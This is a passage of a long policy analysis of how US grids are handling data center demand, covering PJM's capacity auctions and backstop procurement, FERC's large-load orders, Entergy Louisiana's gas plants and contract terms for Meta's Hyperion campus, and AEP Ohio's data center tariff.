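China is adding generating capacity much faster than the US. Its National Energy Administration reported about 3,350 GW at the end of 2024, up 14.6%, or roughly 430 GW, from a year before. The US has been adding around 50 GW a year, less than 4% of its fleet. The Chinese government plans large wind and solar bases together with the transmission lines that will serve them, and state-owned companies build the lines without waiting for individual developers to agree to pay.

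Chinese developers can also react to a policy deadline within months. In early 2025 the government announced that solar plants finished after May would not get the old guaranteed prices, and developers installed about 93 GW of solar, including rooftop panels, in May alone. Few US developers could have responded to the tax law that way, because they would still have been waiting to connect.

This is weaker evidence than the Texas comparison, because China's electricity demand has grown much faster than America's and figures for its added capacity don't show how long each project waited. Building quickly has caused problems there too. In the early 2010s, China built wind farms faster than transmission lines, and in 2016 it wasted about 17% of the wind power it could have generated. Line construction caught up over the following years, and the existing wind farms could then use the new lines.

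## Data center demand and PJM's capacity auctions

A new power plant often takes five years to connect, so a grid operator has to estimate demand long before that demand arrives. PJM does this for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its region includes Northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the US. PJM uses its forecast in a capacity auction, which pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year. Capacity for the year starting in June 2024 cost $2.2 billion. In the latest auction, for the year starting in June 2028, it cost $16.4 billion, and PJM still fell short of its reliability target.

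### From a developer's request to a forecast

A data center developer asks the local utility for power. The utility tells PJM how much new demand it expects from large loads (single customers that draw tens of megawatts or more), and PJM adjusts its demand forecast. PJM relies on the utilities' reports because it has no queue for large loads like the one for power plants (PJM, 2026). In September 2026, 12 utilities presented figures for the forecast that PJM will publish in January 2027.

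The figures can include the same project more than once. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data center and asks four utilities how soon each could supply it. Each request is real, but a forecast that includes all four contains 1,500 MW that nobody intends to use. Developers have a good reason to do this because a request costs little compared with a delay, and power plant developers apply at several sites for the same reason. If two of the four utilities are outside PJM, PJM can't find all the duplicates by comparing its own utilities' lists.

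A developer that makes only one request may still change its mind. A company asking in 2026 for power in 2029 is planning for chips that Nvidia has not yet released and customers it may not have. OpenAI's decision not to expand at Abilene, Texas, removed 600 MW of expected demand at that one site, more than all the new generating capacity in PJM's latest auction.

PJM tightened its procedure in 2026. Utilities must now report the status of each customer's contract, ask whether the customer has made the same request elsewhere, and let state regulators comment. For the first years of the forecast, PJM looks for firm commitments, such as an obligation to take electric service, but later years can include less certain projects. PJM also hired a consulting firm, Charles River Associates, to estimate data center growth independently, based on AI adoption and limits on power and materials.

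Small errors in the demand forecast have large effects on the shortfall. The July 2026 auction assumed a peak demand of about 166 GW and ended 6.8 GW short. Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads. By early November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 0.63 GW to fill the gap, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. A 4% cut in forecast peak demand would explain the whole drop.

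### How the auction works

PJM sets a target equal to forecast peak demand plus a reserve. It credits each plant with less than its maximum output, to allow for the chance that the plant won't be running when it is most needed. Owners offer this credited capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. At $325, a plant with 500 MW of credited capacity earns about $59 million a year for being available, in addition to what it earns from selling electricity. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

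PJM normally holds the auction more than three years before the year it covers, but recent auctions have been late. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices and totals below.

| Year covered (from June) | Results published | Time ahead | Price per MW per day | Total | New and expanded plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | 10 months | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | Less than in 2026/27 |
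| 2026/27 | July 2025 | 10 months | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 2,669 MW |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | 17 months | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 774 MW |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | 23 months | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 525 MW |

The price for 2024/25 had been $28.92. Data centers explain only part of the ninefold jump that followed, because PJM also changed how it credits plants that year, which reduced the capacity on offer. The totals overstate what customers pay, since some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

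PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in the table to data centers, including $6.3 billion from the July 2026 auction (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Many of these data centers did not exist yet. According to *AI for AI*, the monitor attributed 40% of the December 2025 auction's costs to data centers that were expected to open in 2027 and 2028.

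Data centers can account for such a large share of the cost because everyone pays the same price per MW. Suppose customers need 100 MW and the price is $100 per MW a day, for a total of $10,000 a day. A data center then adds 5 MW, which forces PJM to accept more expensive offers and doubles the price. The total is now $21,000 a day. The data center pays $1,000 of that, and the other customers pay $20,000, twice as much as before, for the same capacity.

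### Why high prices bring few new plants

High capacity prices are supposed to attract more supply, and at first they did. Within a year of the July 2024 auction, owners had withdrawn plans to retire 17 generating units with about 1,100 MW of connection rights, according to PJM (2025). The next auction brought in 2,669 MW from new and expanded plants. Owners can make such changes quickly, but only once. New supply then fell in each of the next two auctions, although the price hardly changed. In July 2026 it was 525 MW, of which 208 MW came from expansions of existing or planned plants.

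The larger response has to come from new plants, and most of them take longer to build than the time between an auction and the year it covers. PJM estimates that a gas plant takes at least four years, and *AI for AI* puts the wait for a new gas turbine at five to seven. A developer that decided to build when it saw the July 2024 price would open its plant in mid-2028 at the earliest, and more likely between 2029 and 2031. By mid-2028, three of the four years in the table will be over. The auctions for those three years totaled $47 billion, and households pay their share of that through their electricity bills long before the new plant can lower the price.

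In June 2026 FERC approved a fast track for up to 10 large projects a year that can open within three years, according to Howland's *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects* (2026). The auction held the following month was for capacity needed only 23 months later, so even some of these projects could open too late. PJM is working to restore the full three-year lead time, which would be long enough for these projects and most batteries but not for a typical gas plant.

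The auction also sets payments for only one year, while a gas plant lasts 30 to 40. A plant that opens in 2030 will earn the prices set for 2030 and later years. The price fell from $165 in 2018/19 to $29 in 2024/25 before rising sharply, and every new plant pushes it down. A lender therefore has little reason to treat $325 as reliable income. Longer contracts would help more than another price increase. In June 2026 PJM began matching large customers with suppliers for private contracts, often for 10 years or more.

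### Capping the price

PJM, the governors of its 13 states and FERC agreed on a price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for four auctions, starting with the one held in July 2025. All three auctions so far have ended at the cap.

PJM also calculated what the July 2026 results would have been without these limits. The price would have been $555 in most of the region and $777 in northern Illinois. The total cost would have risen by $13.3 billion, but PJM would have bought only 77 MW more. It had already accepted 99% of the capacity on offer, so a higher price would mostly have paid existing plants more.

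However, the calculation uses the offers that owners made, and PJM acknowledges that they might have offered differently without a cap. PJM also warns that a cap can reduce investment. The calculation leaves out any plant that needs $450 to be worth building, because it would not be among the July offers. The cap covers only one more auction, but investors who have seen governors demand it may expect them to demand another cap later.

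The cap looks sensible for auctions held less than two years before the delivery year, because few developers could respond to a higher price in that time. The case for it would be weaker if PJM returned to holding auctions three years ahead.

### Buying emergency capacity

The last two auctions were the first in which PJM as a whole missed its reliability target, which allows for one shortage every ten years. For 2028/29, the target requires a reserve of 20% above peak demand, but PJM secured 14.7%, which makes blackouts more likely. PJM's rules require a "backstop" auction after three such shortfalls in a row, but PJM decided to act after two.

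PJM's backstop auction plan would pay for new capacity for up to 15 years, at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. The main argument for the plan is that it would give developers a long-term income to borrow against, which the ordinary auction does not. PJM told FERC that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

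The argument against PJM's plan to buy power is that customers could be paying until the 2040s for purchases based on a 2026 forecast. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the plan could expose customers to up to $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

PJM had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21, 2026. On September 29 FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly because of concerns about who would pay. The delay turned out to be useful, because without it PJM could have committed to 6,831 MW just before the forecasts fell. At the maximum price, that much capacity would cost $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years. If PJM needs only the 630 MW that Jefferies mentioned, the maximum is about $1.9 billion over the same period. The lower forecasts could be wrong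 too, but PJM can buy more later, whereas it could not easily have canceled 15-year commitments.

Under the amended plan that PJM (2026) filed on October 29, bidding would open on March 1, 2027, and PJM would recalculate the target before choosing the winners. It would publish the results on May 10, less than 13 months before the 2028/29 year begins. A new gas plant could not be ready by then, so any capacity added by then will probably come from batteries, expansions or customers who agree to use less power.

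PJM would divide the cost according to how much large-load demand each area is expected to add between summer 2026 and 2028/29. But it would bill the electricity suppliers, and the states would decide how to split the bill between data centers and households. PJM has said the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers. In October the Energy Department urged PJM to track whether each project opens, is late, shrinks or disappears, so that the costs fall on the customers responsible for them, according to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026).

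### The dispute over the December auction

PJM's next ordinary auction, for 2029/30, is scheduled for December 9 to 15, 2026, a few weeks before the new forecast comes out. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to wait until it had taken data centers out of the forecast, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026) estimates that going ahead could add $5–10 billion in costs. The upper end looks high, because at July's volumes a fall in the price from the cap to the floor would save about $7.6 billion.

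PJM's board refused the advocates' request on November 25, and two days later they took it to FERC. PJM argues that the cap already protects customers and that a delay would be disruptive, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). The cap limits what customers pay, but they would still pay too much if an inflated forecast kept the price at the cap when it should have been lower.

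Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, wants to change the timing permanently and has asked FERC to order a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the year it covers, according to Howland's *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (2026). By then PJM would know which data centers were nearly finished, so it would rarely pay for capacity to serve data centers that never get built. But a prompt auction gives developers no time to build after they see the price, so a utility or the data centers themselves would have to commit to new plants years earlier. PJM's own plan to look three years ahead gives developers more time but relies on a less certain forecast.

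### Six federal orders in place of one rule

The federal government has concentrated on how large loads connect to the grid. On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department told FERC to write national rules for connecting these loads in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" way, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). FERC asked for comments and received more than 3,500 pages.

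In December 2025 FERC took up a narrower problem and ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers built beside power plants, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) describes. Such a data center may be able to open without waiting for a new power line, but it uses electricity the plant could have sold to others and may still need the grid when the plant is down. In June 2026 FERC accepted some of PJM's proposed rules and told it to revise others, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

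On June 18, 2026, FERC answered the Energy Department's proposal with six orders, one for each regional grid operator it regulates. Each operator had 60 days to show why its existing rules were still fair without clear terms for large loads, or to propose better ones. FERC suggested counting a customer as a large load if it uses at least 50 MW at one site and connects at 69 kilovolts or more, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). In its order to PJM, FERC asked for agreements that make large customers pay for the grid upgrades they need, and for a flexible service for those willing to limit their use of the grid.

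FERC acted under section 206 of the Federal Power Act partly for speed. That section lets FERC investigate an operator's existing rules without waiting for a complaint and set new ones itself if it finds them unfair. For a national rule, FERC would have had to publish a proposal, collect more comments and issue a final version, and then each operator would have had to file its own plan for carrying it out. Order 2023 followed that process, and after three years PJM still had no final approved rules under it. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would set new rules itself if the operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

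FERC also had a legal reason to issue separate orders. States regulate electricity sales to retail customers, including most data centers, so a national rule on how these customers connect could have led to lawsuits over FERC's authority. Energy analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) think the six orders protect FERC from such lawsuits for now. Separate orders also let FERC account for regional differences, such as SPP's existing special process for large loads.

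The orders did not change any rules by themselves, and they leave out most of Texas and places without a regional operator, including much of the Southeast.

FERC was also concerned that regions could not plan enough generation to keep up with requests to connect large loads, according to the National Law Review, and it gave the grid operators 30 days to report what they were doing about it. But connecting data centers faster does not speed up power plant construction, and could make the shortage worse.

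### What the operators answered

The answers were due on August 17, but FERC had allowed operators to ask for up to 90 more days. PJM and its utilities requested an extension in July, saying they needed time to consult PJM's members and write new rules. FERC (2026) agreed on August 14 and moved the deadline to November 16.

PJM had proposed a "connect and manage" plan, under which data centers could connect quickly but would have to cut their power use during shortages unless they had brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The ruling removed, at least for now, one of the few measures that could have worked within the time it takes to build a data center.

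Five grid operators had filed proposals by November 19 (Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026). PJM wants to study new power plants and large loads together in a one-year review, while others concentrated on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for customers that bring their own capacity (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). FERC normally has 60 days to rule on such filings, so the first decisions should come around mid-January 2027, almost 15 months after the Energy Department's proposal.

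PJM's idea has a clear advantage, since a plant built near a new data center may need fewer grid upgrades than two separate studies would suggest. But it could also expose data centers to the queue's restudies, because a canceled power plant could delay nearby data centers, and vice versa. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that this "mega queue" would slow down both plants and data centers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity customers and had supported PJM's request for more time in August.

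## Gas plants for Meta's data center in Louisiana

Utilities in Louisiana own power plants and need permission from an elected state commission to build more, whereas PJM relies on an auction to attract new plants. Entergy Louisiana is building three gas plants for Hyperion, Meta's data center campus in rural Richland Parish, and wants to build seven more. Entergy can plan new plants around a particular customer, which PJM cannot do. But Meta has signed power contracts for only 15 and 20 years, and the plants should run for 30 years or more.

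### How long each promise lasts

| Commitment | Duration | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease on the campus | 4 years at first, with options to extend | Meta |
| Guarantee of the campus's value | First 16 years of operation, up to a cap | Meta |
| Power contract for the first data center | 15 years, with up to three 5-year extensions | Laidley, a Meta subsidiary, with a guarantee from Meta |
| Power contract for the second data center | 20 years | Evest, another Meta subsidiary |
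| Bonds that help pay for the campus | Due in 2049 | Investment funds that own most of the campus |
| Gas plants | 30 years or more | Entergy, which recovers the cost through customers' bills |

The lease is shorter than the five and a half years over which Meta depreciates most of its servers. With all three extensions, the first power contract would last 30 years, about as long as customers will be paying for the plants. Nothing in the public documents requires Meta to extend the contract.

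### Three plants in ten months

Entergy asked the commission on October 30, 2024, to approve three combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. They would produce 2,262 MW and cost $3.2 billion. The commission approved them four to one on August 20, 2025. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) put Entergy's whole investment, including transmission, at about $5 billion.

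Entergy saved time by not inviting competing bids, which Louisiana utilities normally have to do before building a plant themselves. Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, said the bidding process would have added a year, according to the transcript of the meeting from the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025). Entergy instead relied on turbine bids that its Texas affiliate had collected for another plant. By the time of the vote, Entergy had fixed the price of the turbines and other major equipment, but not the cost of labor, concrete and steel.

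The commission also voted without waiting for a recommendation from the judge who had heard the evidence. It relied on a settlement between Entergy, the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. Under the terms set out in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), the three plants are resources for all of the utility's customers, and Entergy is entitled to a reasonable chance to recover what it prudently spends on them.

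The commission approved the plants but expressly did not approve Meta's power contract or the guarantees behind it. Dana Shelton, a lawyer for the commission's staff, argued that this kept the commission free to act if the contract failed to protect other customers. If the commission finds that Entergy mismanaged construction or the contract, it can make Entergy's shareholders absorb some of the cost. But if Entergy manages both well and Meta leaves when the contract ends, the settlement appears to give the commission little reason to make shareholders pay.

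Davante Lewis, the commissioner who voted no, objected that a private company's goals had driven the deal. A group of about 28 industrial companies, including ExxonMobil and Dow, also opposed it. They said the data center would raise Entergy's electricity needs in the state by roughly 30% and expose existing customers to "unprecedented risk". The companies buy large amounts of power from the same system, so they would share any costs that Meta left unpaid.

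### The Blue Owl joint venture

Meta (2025) announced Hyperion's financing in October 2025, two months after the vote. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% of a joint venture that will build and own the campus, and Meta owns the rest. The partners expect to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, raised partly by selling bonds to PIMCO and other investors. The venture paid Meta about $3 billion for work it had already done and land it had contributed.

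Meta has a four-year lease on the campus, and nobody knows how much computing the company will need in the 2030s. To reassure investors, Meta also guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years. For example, if the guaranteed value were 100 when Meta left and the campus were worth only 70, Meta would owe investors 30. If the guarantee were capped at 20, Meta would owe 20 and investors would lose the other 10. Meta's announcement does not include the cap or all the conditions for payment.

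The financing weakens an argument Hand made to the commission in August, when he questioned why Meta would invest more than $10 billion in Richland Parish and then leave after 15 years. Under the October deal, Meta owns only a fifth of the campus and can decline to renew its lease much sooner than that. It might still stay because moving servers is expensive and it might owe a large payment under the guarantee. The commissioners voted before Meta announced these lease terms.

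Giving up the buildings would not end the power contract, so Laidley would still owe Entergy the minimum charges or a termination fee. A new tenant might also take over the campus and need the same electricity, so demand for the plants could outlast a short lease.

### Seven more plants

Entergy and Meta agreed in March 2026 on seven more gas plants for a second data center at the site. *The Alliance Webinar Presentation*, slides from the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA, 2026), puts the ten plants' combined capacity at 7,540 MW. Entergy Louisiana's existing plants total 10,927 MW. The new request also includes 2,500 MW of solar power and 600 MW of batteries. IEEFA, which favors moving away from fossil fuels, noted that Entergy wanted the request approved in less than eight months, although it covered more than twice the gas capacity of the first request.

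The ten plants may cost more than the estimate of nearly $11 billion reported by Fortune (2026). In April, Entergy's parent company raised its four-year spending plan by $14 billion, to $57 billion, mainly to build gas plants for Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026). The earlier plan probably included the first three plants, but some of the increase may be for transmission and other work.

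Lewis had asked before the 2025 vote how Entergy was planning for growth, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had talked about a 5 GW campus. Hand replied that Entergy was planning for 2.2 GW of computing, which matched the contract under review. The commission therefore considered the first three plants without examining what a much larger campus would need.

The commission now has several related proposals at different stages:

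| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two plants in Richland Parish and one at Killona, in southern Louisiana | Approved in August 2025 |
| Seven more gas plants and transmission lines for Meta's second data center | Vote due on December 16 |
| Purchase of Cottonwood, a 1,263 MW gas plant in Texas | Settlement filed on December 4, vote due on December 16 |
| Westlake and Waterford 6, two gas plants outside the group of ten | Separate application filed in February 2026 |

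Entergy held a ceremony in December 2025 to mark the start of construction on the two Richland Parish plants (T&D World, 2025). By November 2026, one of the first three plants had gone over its original budget, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026).

A court could delay the commission's vote on the next seven plants. Three groups have asked a judge in Baton Rouge to stop the commission from using its new fast-track procedure, which they say it adopted without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

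### Who pays for the years before the plants open

The dispute over the Cottonwood plant is about a cost that Entergy did not include in its original agreement with Meta. Entergy says it needs the 21-year-old plant to avoid a power shortage. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, found that Entergy needed more power partly to cover the period before the gas plants for Meta's data center were ready, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (July 2026).

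Sisung had anticipated a similar problem at the August 2025 meeting, where he said that Meta's first data center would use up Entergy's spare generation, so the next large project would not have the same cushion. Entergy then agreed to supply a second, much larger data center.

Phillip May, who runs Entergy Louisiana, disputes that Meta caused the shortage. He points to a 2023 plan, made before Meta chose Louisiana, that showed a shortage starting in 2027, and to growing demand from gas export terminals, steelmakers and chemical plants. Sisung agrees that Entergy would have needed more power eventually. But *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that, in testimony filed with the December settlement, he called the timing and size of Meta's demand "the principal drivers of the near-term shortfall". These positions are compatible. Even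 if Entergy would have bought or built a plant in the 2030s anyway, its customers lose money if they have to start paying for one several years early.

Entergy had withdrawn the purchase over its cost to customers, according to Straight Arrow's *Louisiana utility's plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost*. Under the new settlement, Laidley would contribute $238 million to Entergy's Westlake plant, reducing what other customers pay for it. The seller of Cottonwood would cut its price by $100 million and get $93 million back by charging more for equipment for Meta's second data center. Evest would cover that increase through its power bills. Meta would therefore pay $331 million in all.

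With these payments, Cottonwood would add $3.60 a month to a typical household's bill in the first year, compared with $7.27 under Entergy's original proposal. Sisung expects the net cost to fall to 84 cents a month after Westlake opens, which Entergy projects for October 2030. He also says delays to other power projects have strengthened the case for buying Cottonwood, though he still expects Entergy to have more capacity than it needs at first.

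The settlement is evidence against Entergy's claim that Meta already paid its full cost. If Sisung is right about the cause of the shortage, the first agreement left other customers with a cost that came sooner because of Meta, and Meta agreed to pay part of it only after months of controversy. The dispute also shows why reviewing projects one at a time is useful, since the commission's staff could use the larger request to reopen the question of who should pay.

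### A simple stranded-cost calculation

Suppose Entergy spreads the $3.2 billion cost of the first three plants evenly over 30 years, at about $107 million a year. If the campus and the plants opened together, Meta's first lease term would end after four years, with about $2.8 billion still unpaid. After 15 years, $1.6 billion would still be unpaid.

These figures leave out the return that customers pay on the unpaid balance. Because that balance shrinks, a plant costs customers most in its first years. Sisung gave this as a reason why a contract covering the first half of a plant's life pays for more than half of its total cost. With an illustrative return of 8% a year, and leaving out fuel, taxes and maintenance, the totals would be:

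| How Entergy spreads the cost | Charges in years 1–15 | Charges in years 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 years | $4.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Over 15 years | $5.2 billion | Nothing |

Under the 30-year schedule, Meta would pay about 63% of the total if it covered every charge for 15 years and then left. Customers would owe the remaining $2.6 billion but would also have the plants.

The 15-year schedule would recover the plants' construction cost over the term of Meta's contract. Meta's payments would be only about 15% higher in total, because paying off the plants sooner reduces the return owed on them. But Meta would owe more of the money early, with the first year's charge rising from about $363 million to $469 million. It might have refused those terms or chosen another state. If it had accepted, other customers would have had no construction cost left to pay when the contract ended.

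The real contract may cover less than 15 years of the plants' operation. Hand told the commission that the term expires in 2041, so it presumably begins in 2026. Entergy expected construction to take three to four years, so the plants would open in 2028 or 2029 and be 12 or 13 years old when the contract ended. On the 30-year schedule, $1.8 to $1.9 billion would still be unpaid.

Meta's payments before the plants open could make up for the missing years. The settlement allows Entergy to set aside some of the revenue from Meta and use it to reduce later rates, but the details are in a confidential attachment. If that money runs out, Entergy can ask the commission to let it recover any shortfall in full.

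### What Meta would owe if it left

Other customers are better protected than Meta's four-year lease suggests, because Meta must pay minimum charges until the contract expires. Sisung told the commission that these charges cover the full cost of the three plants, including any overruns, whether or not Meta uses the electricity. They also cover power that Entergy buys to meet the rest of Meta's demand.

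Meta is separately paying for its own substations and the lines that reach them, but the settlement lets Entergy use general rates to recover the cost of a new 60-mile line elsewhere in northern Louisiana. Entergy must not charge other customers for any further grid upgrades needed solely for Meta.

If Meta ended the contract early, it would owe a termination fee based on the plants' original estimated cost. Unlike the minimum charges, the fee does not rise with cost overruns. Entergy told the staff that it had asked Meta for a fee that would rise with overruns but failed to get one.

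If the plants cost $3.84 billion, 20% more than planned, and Meta left after four years, about $3.33 billion would be unpaid. If the fee covered only the unpaid part of the original estimate, Meta would pay $2.77 billion, leaving a gap of about $550 million. Sisung argued that customers could offset such a gap with the value of the plants. Shelton pointed out that a gap would require both an overrun and an early departure. At least one plant has now exceeded its estimated cost.

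Meta's subsidiary Laidley signed the power contract, so the promises would be worth little if Meta could abandon Laidley, a concern opponents raised in 2025. Meta has guaranteed Laidley's obligations, and the staff had Entergy obtain a legal opinion that the guarantee was enforceable. Hand noted that Meta's market value was approaching $2 trillion, more than that of any large US bank that might have provided a letter of credit instead. Other industrial customers typically give Entergy a deposit worth two or three months of electricity.

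A guarantee from Meta protects well against the failure of one data center, because Meta's advertising business would still be making money, but less well against a collapse that hurts the whole company. Entergy must therefore report to the commission each quarter whether the guarantees cover everything it has spent so far.

Critics are right that Meta has more freedom to leave than Entergy's other customers, but its power contract binds it for longer than its first lease term. For a campus that starts operating in 2029, Meta could leave the buildings when that term ends in 2033, but would have to pay for power, directly or through the fee, until the contract ends in 2041. Its guarantee to investors would expire in 2045, the bonds would come due in 2049, and Entergy would finish recovering the cost of the plants around 2059. During the 2040s, Meta could leave with few obligations for the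 first data center, while other customers would still be paying for the plants built to power it.

### Whether anyone else would need the plants

Entergy says customers would want the plants if Meta left. According to Hand, by 2041 about 17,000 MW of the newer gas plants in MISO's southern region will be 30 to 40 years old, and another 10,000 MW of older units will be more than 55. The plants built for Meta, which Hand called "half paid for generators", could replace some of them. Before Meta arrived, Entergy assumed in its plans that it would add four new gas generators between 2041 and 2044.

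On the simple 30-year schedule, customers would take over 2,262 MW of capacity for the $1.6 billion still owed, or about $710 per kilowatt, half the original cost. If they needed that capacity, the plants could easily be worth the price. But if cheaper solar power and batteries had made gas plants uneconomic by then, customers would still have to pay. When Lewis asked about this, Sisung agreed it was possible but did not think it was likely.

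The argument is more convincing for three plants than for ten. Ten plants would equal almost 70% of Entergy Louisiana's existing capacity, and the aging plants Hand described are spread across four states and have many owners. The 20-year contract would at least delay the problem for the other seven, which would become available to customers years after the first three.

Customers also have less choice than Meta, which can extend its contract if the power is still useful at the contract price, or leave if it finds something better. Customers are therefore more likely to get the plants back when cheaper power is available elsewhere, which is also when the plants are worth least. Meta could leave for reasons unrelated to the price of electricity, but this risk still makes "half paid for" plants riskier for customers to take back than the plants' age alone suggests.

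The settlement offers some protection against building too much. Before Entergy asks for another plant that depends on Meta staying past the first 15 years, it must tell the commission whether Meta has renewed. If Meta leaves, Entergy must try to get the most value from any spare capacity and propose how to use the termination fee.

Entergy also argues that customers benefit while Meta stays. It estimates savings of $2.65 billion, made up of $650 million from the first agreement and $2 billion over 20 years from the second. This is plausible in principle, because a large customer can pay part of the grid's fixed costs, leaving less for other customers to pay. If a utility has fixed costs of 100 and a new customer adds 30 but pays 40, the other customers' share falls from 100 to 90.

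The savings would have to be weighed against what Meta might leave unpaid. Based on Fortune's estimate for all ten plants, the seven newer ones would cost about $7.8 billion, and a third of that, $2.6 billion, would remain after 20 years of a 30-year schedule. With the $1.6 billion left on the first three after 15 years, the total would be $4.2 billion. This is more than the promised savings, but the savings would come earlier and the plants would still have some value. Even without counting the benefit of earlier savings, customers would come out ahead if the plants were then worth more than $1.55 billion in total.

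Meta pays for its own share of the gas that Entergy burns, but demand from ten new plants could also raise the price of gas for everyone. Sisung acknowledged this risk for the first three plants but thought it was acceptable because Louisiana has a large gas supply. IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout*, published on November 30, 2026, argues that the larger plan makes the region too dependent on gas just as prices are likely to rise and become more volatile. It also warns that customers are liable for stranded costs if AI demand is lower than expected.

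### The figures that are still secret

Logan Burke of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, told the commission that the settlement left customers "at the mercy of a nonpublic contract between two corporations". *Meta hides data center info* (Arbaje, 2026), a commentary on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, makes a similar complaint about the larger project. Sisung and Shelton, who advised the commission's staff, said publishing some of the terms would hurt Meta's competitive position. That may be true, but keeping them secret prevents the public from checking Entergy's claim that Meta pays its full cost.

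Several missing figures would answer most of the questions about who bears the risk:

- the minimum charge for each year, and how much of it pays down the cost of the plants
- the termination fee for each year, and the most that Meta's guarantees would pay
- the price Meta would pay if it extended the contract
- the amount of early revenue that Entergy will set aside, and when customers will receive it
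- the assumptions behind the $2.65 billion in savings

The commission's staff and the organizations that took part in the first case could see confidential material if they signed nondisclosure agreements, but they still reached different conclusions. The Sierra Club joined the settlement, while the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed it. Even if the contract were published, people could still disagree about how likely Meta is to renew it and what a gas plant will be worth in 2041.

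It would let outsiders replace the simple calculations above with the real payment schedule. Entergy must give the commission's staff a yearly report on how much power Meta uses and what it pays, but the settlement keeps those reports confidential too.

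## Tariffs and flexible connections for data centers

Entergy negotiated its contract with Meta privately, but Ohio regulators have set public terms for all large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio. Under the tariff they approved in July 2025, a new data center must pay for up to 12 years for most of the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. This protects other customers, but the data center still has to wait for new power lines. It may be able to connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain, or if it generates its own.

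### Paying for reserved capacity

AEP Ohio delivers electricity but leaves generation to competing suppliers, so its tariff covers the cost of lines and substations. Its customers pay for new power plants through PJM's capacity auctions, which the tariff does not change.

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets terms for new data centers above 25 MW. The minimum charge rises with a site's size, from about 64% of reserved capacity at 30 MW to a maximum of 85%, the figure often cited, above roughly 117 MW. A contract lasts for a build-up period of up to four years plus eight more years. After the fifth of those eight years, a customer can leave by paying three years of minimum charges, which is as much as it would owe in minimum charges if it stayed to the end.

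Customers must also post collateral worth half of their total minimum charges, unless they have both a strong credit rating and ample cash. This requirement falls mainly on smaller developers.

AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023, so some applicants waited more than two years for these rules. By then over 50 customers had asked for more than 30,000 MW at about 90 sites, according to the commission's order, which Walmart (2025) submitted to regulators in Florida. Peak demand in central Ohio was about 4,000 MW.

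Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others proposed a rival settlement, according to the state utility commission (PUCO, 2025). It would have applied to any industry, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that its lines were short of capacity. It capped the minimum charge at 75 to 85%, depending on the length of the contract, and let customers who chose longer contracts leave early without a fee. The technology companies had thus accepted long contracts with high minimum charges, and mainly disputed which customers should sign them and how easily those customers could leave.

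### Where the 30 gigawatts went

Once the tariff took effect, applicants had 45 days to request a study. They had to control a site and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000. AEP Ohio then studied the requests and offered contracts. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* gives the results, taken from a letter the utility sent to regulators in February 2026.

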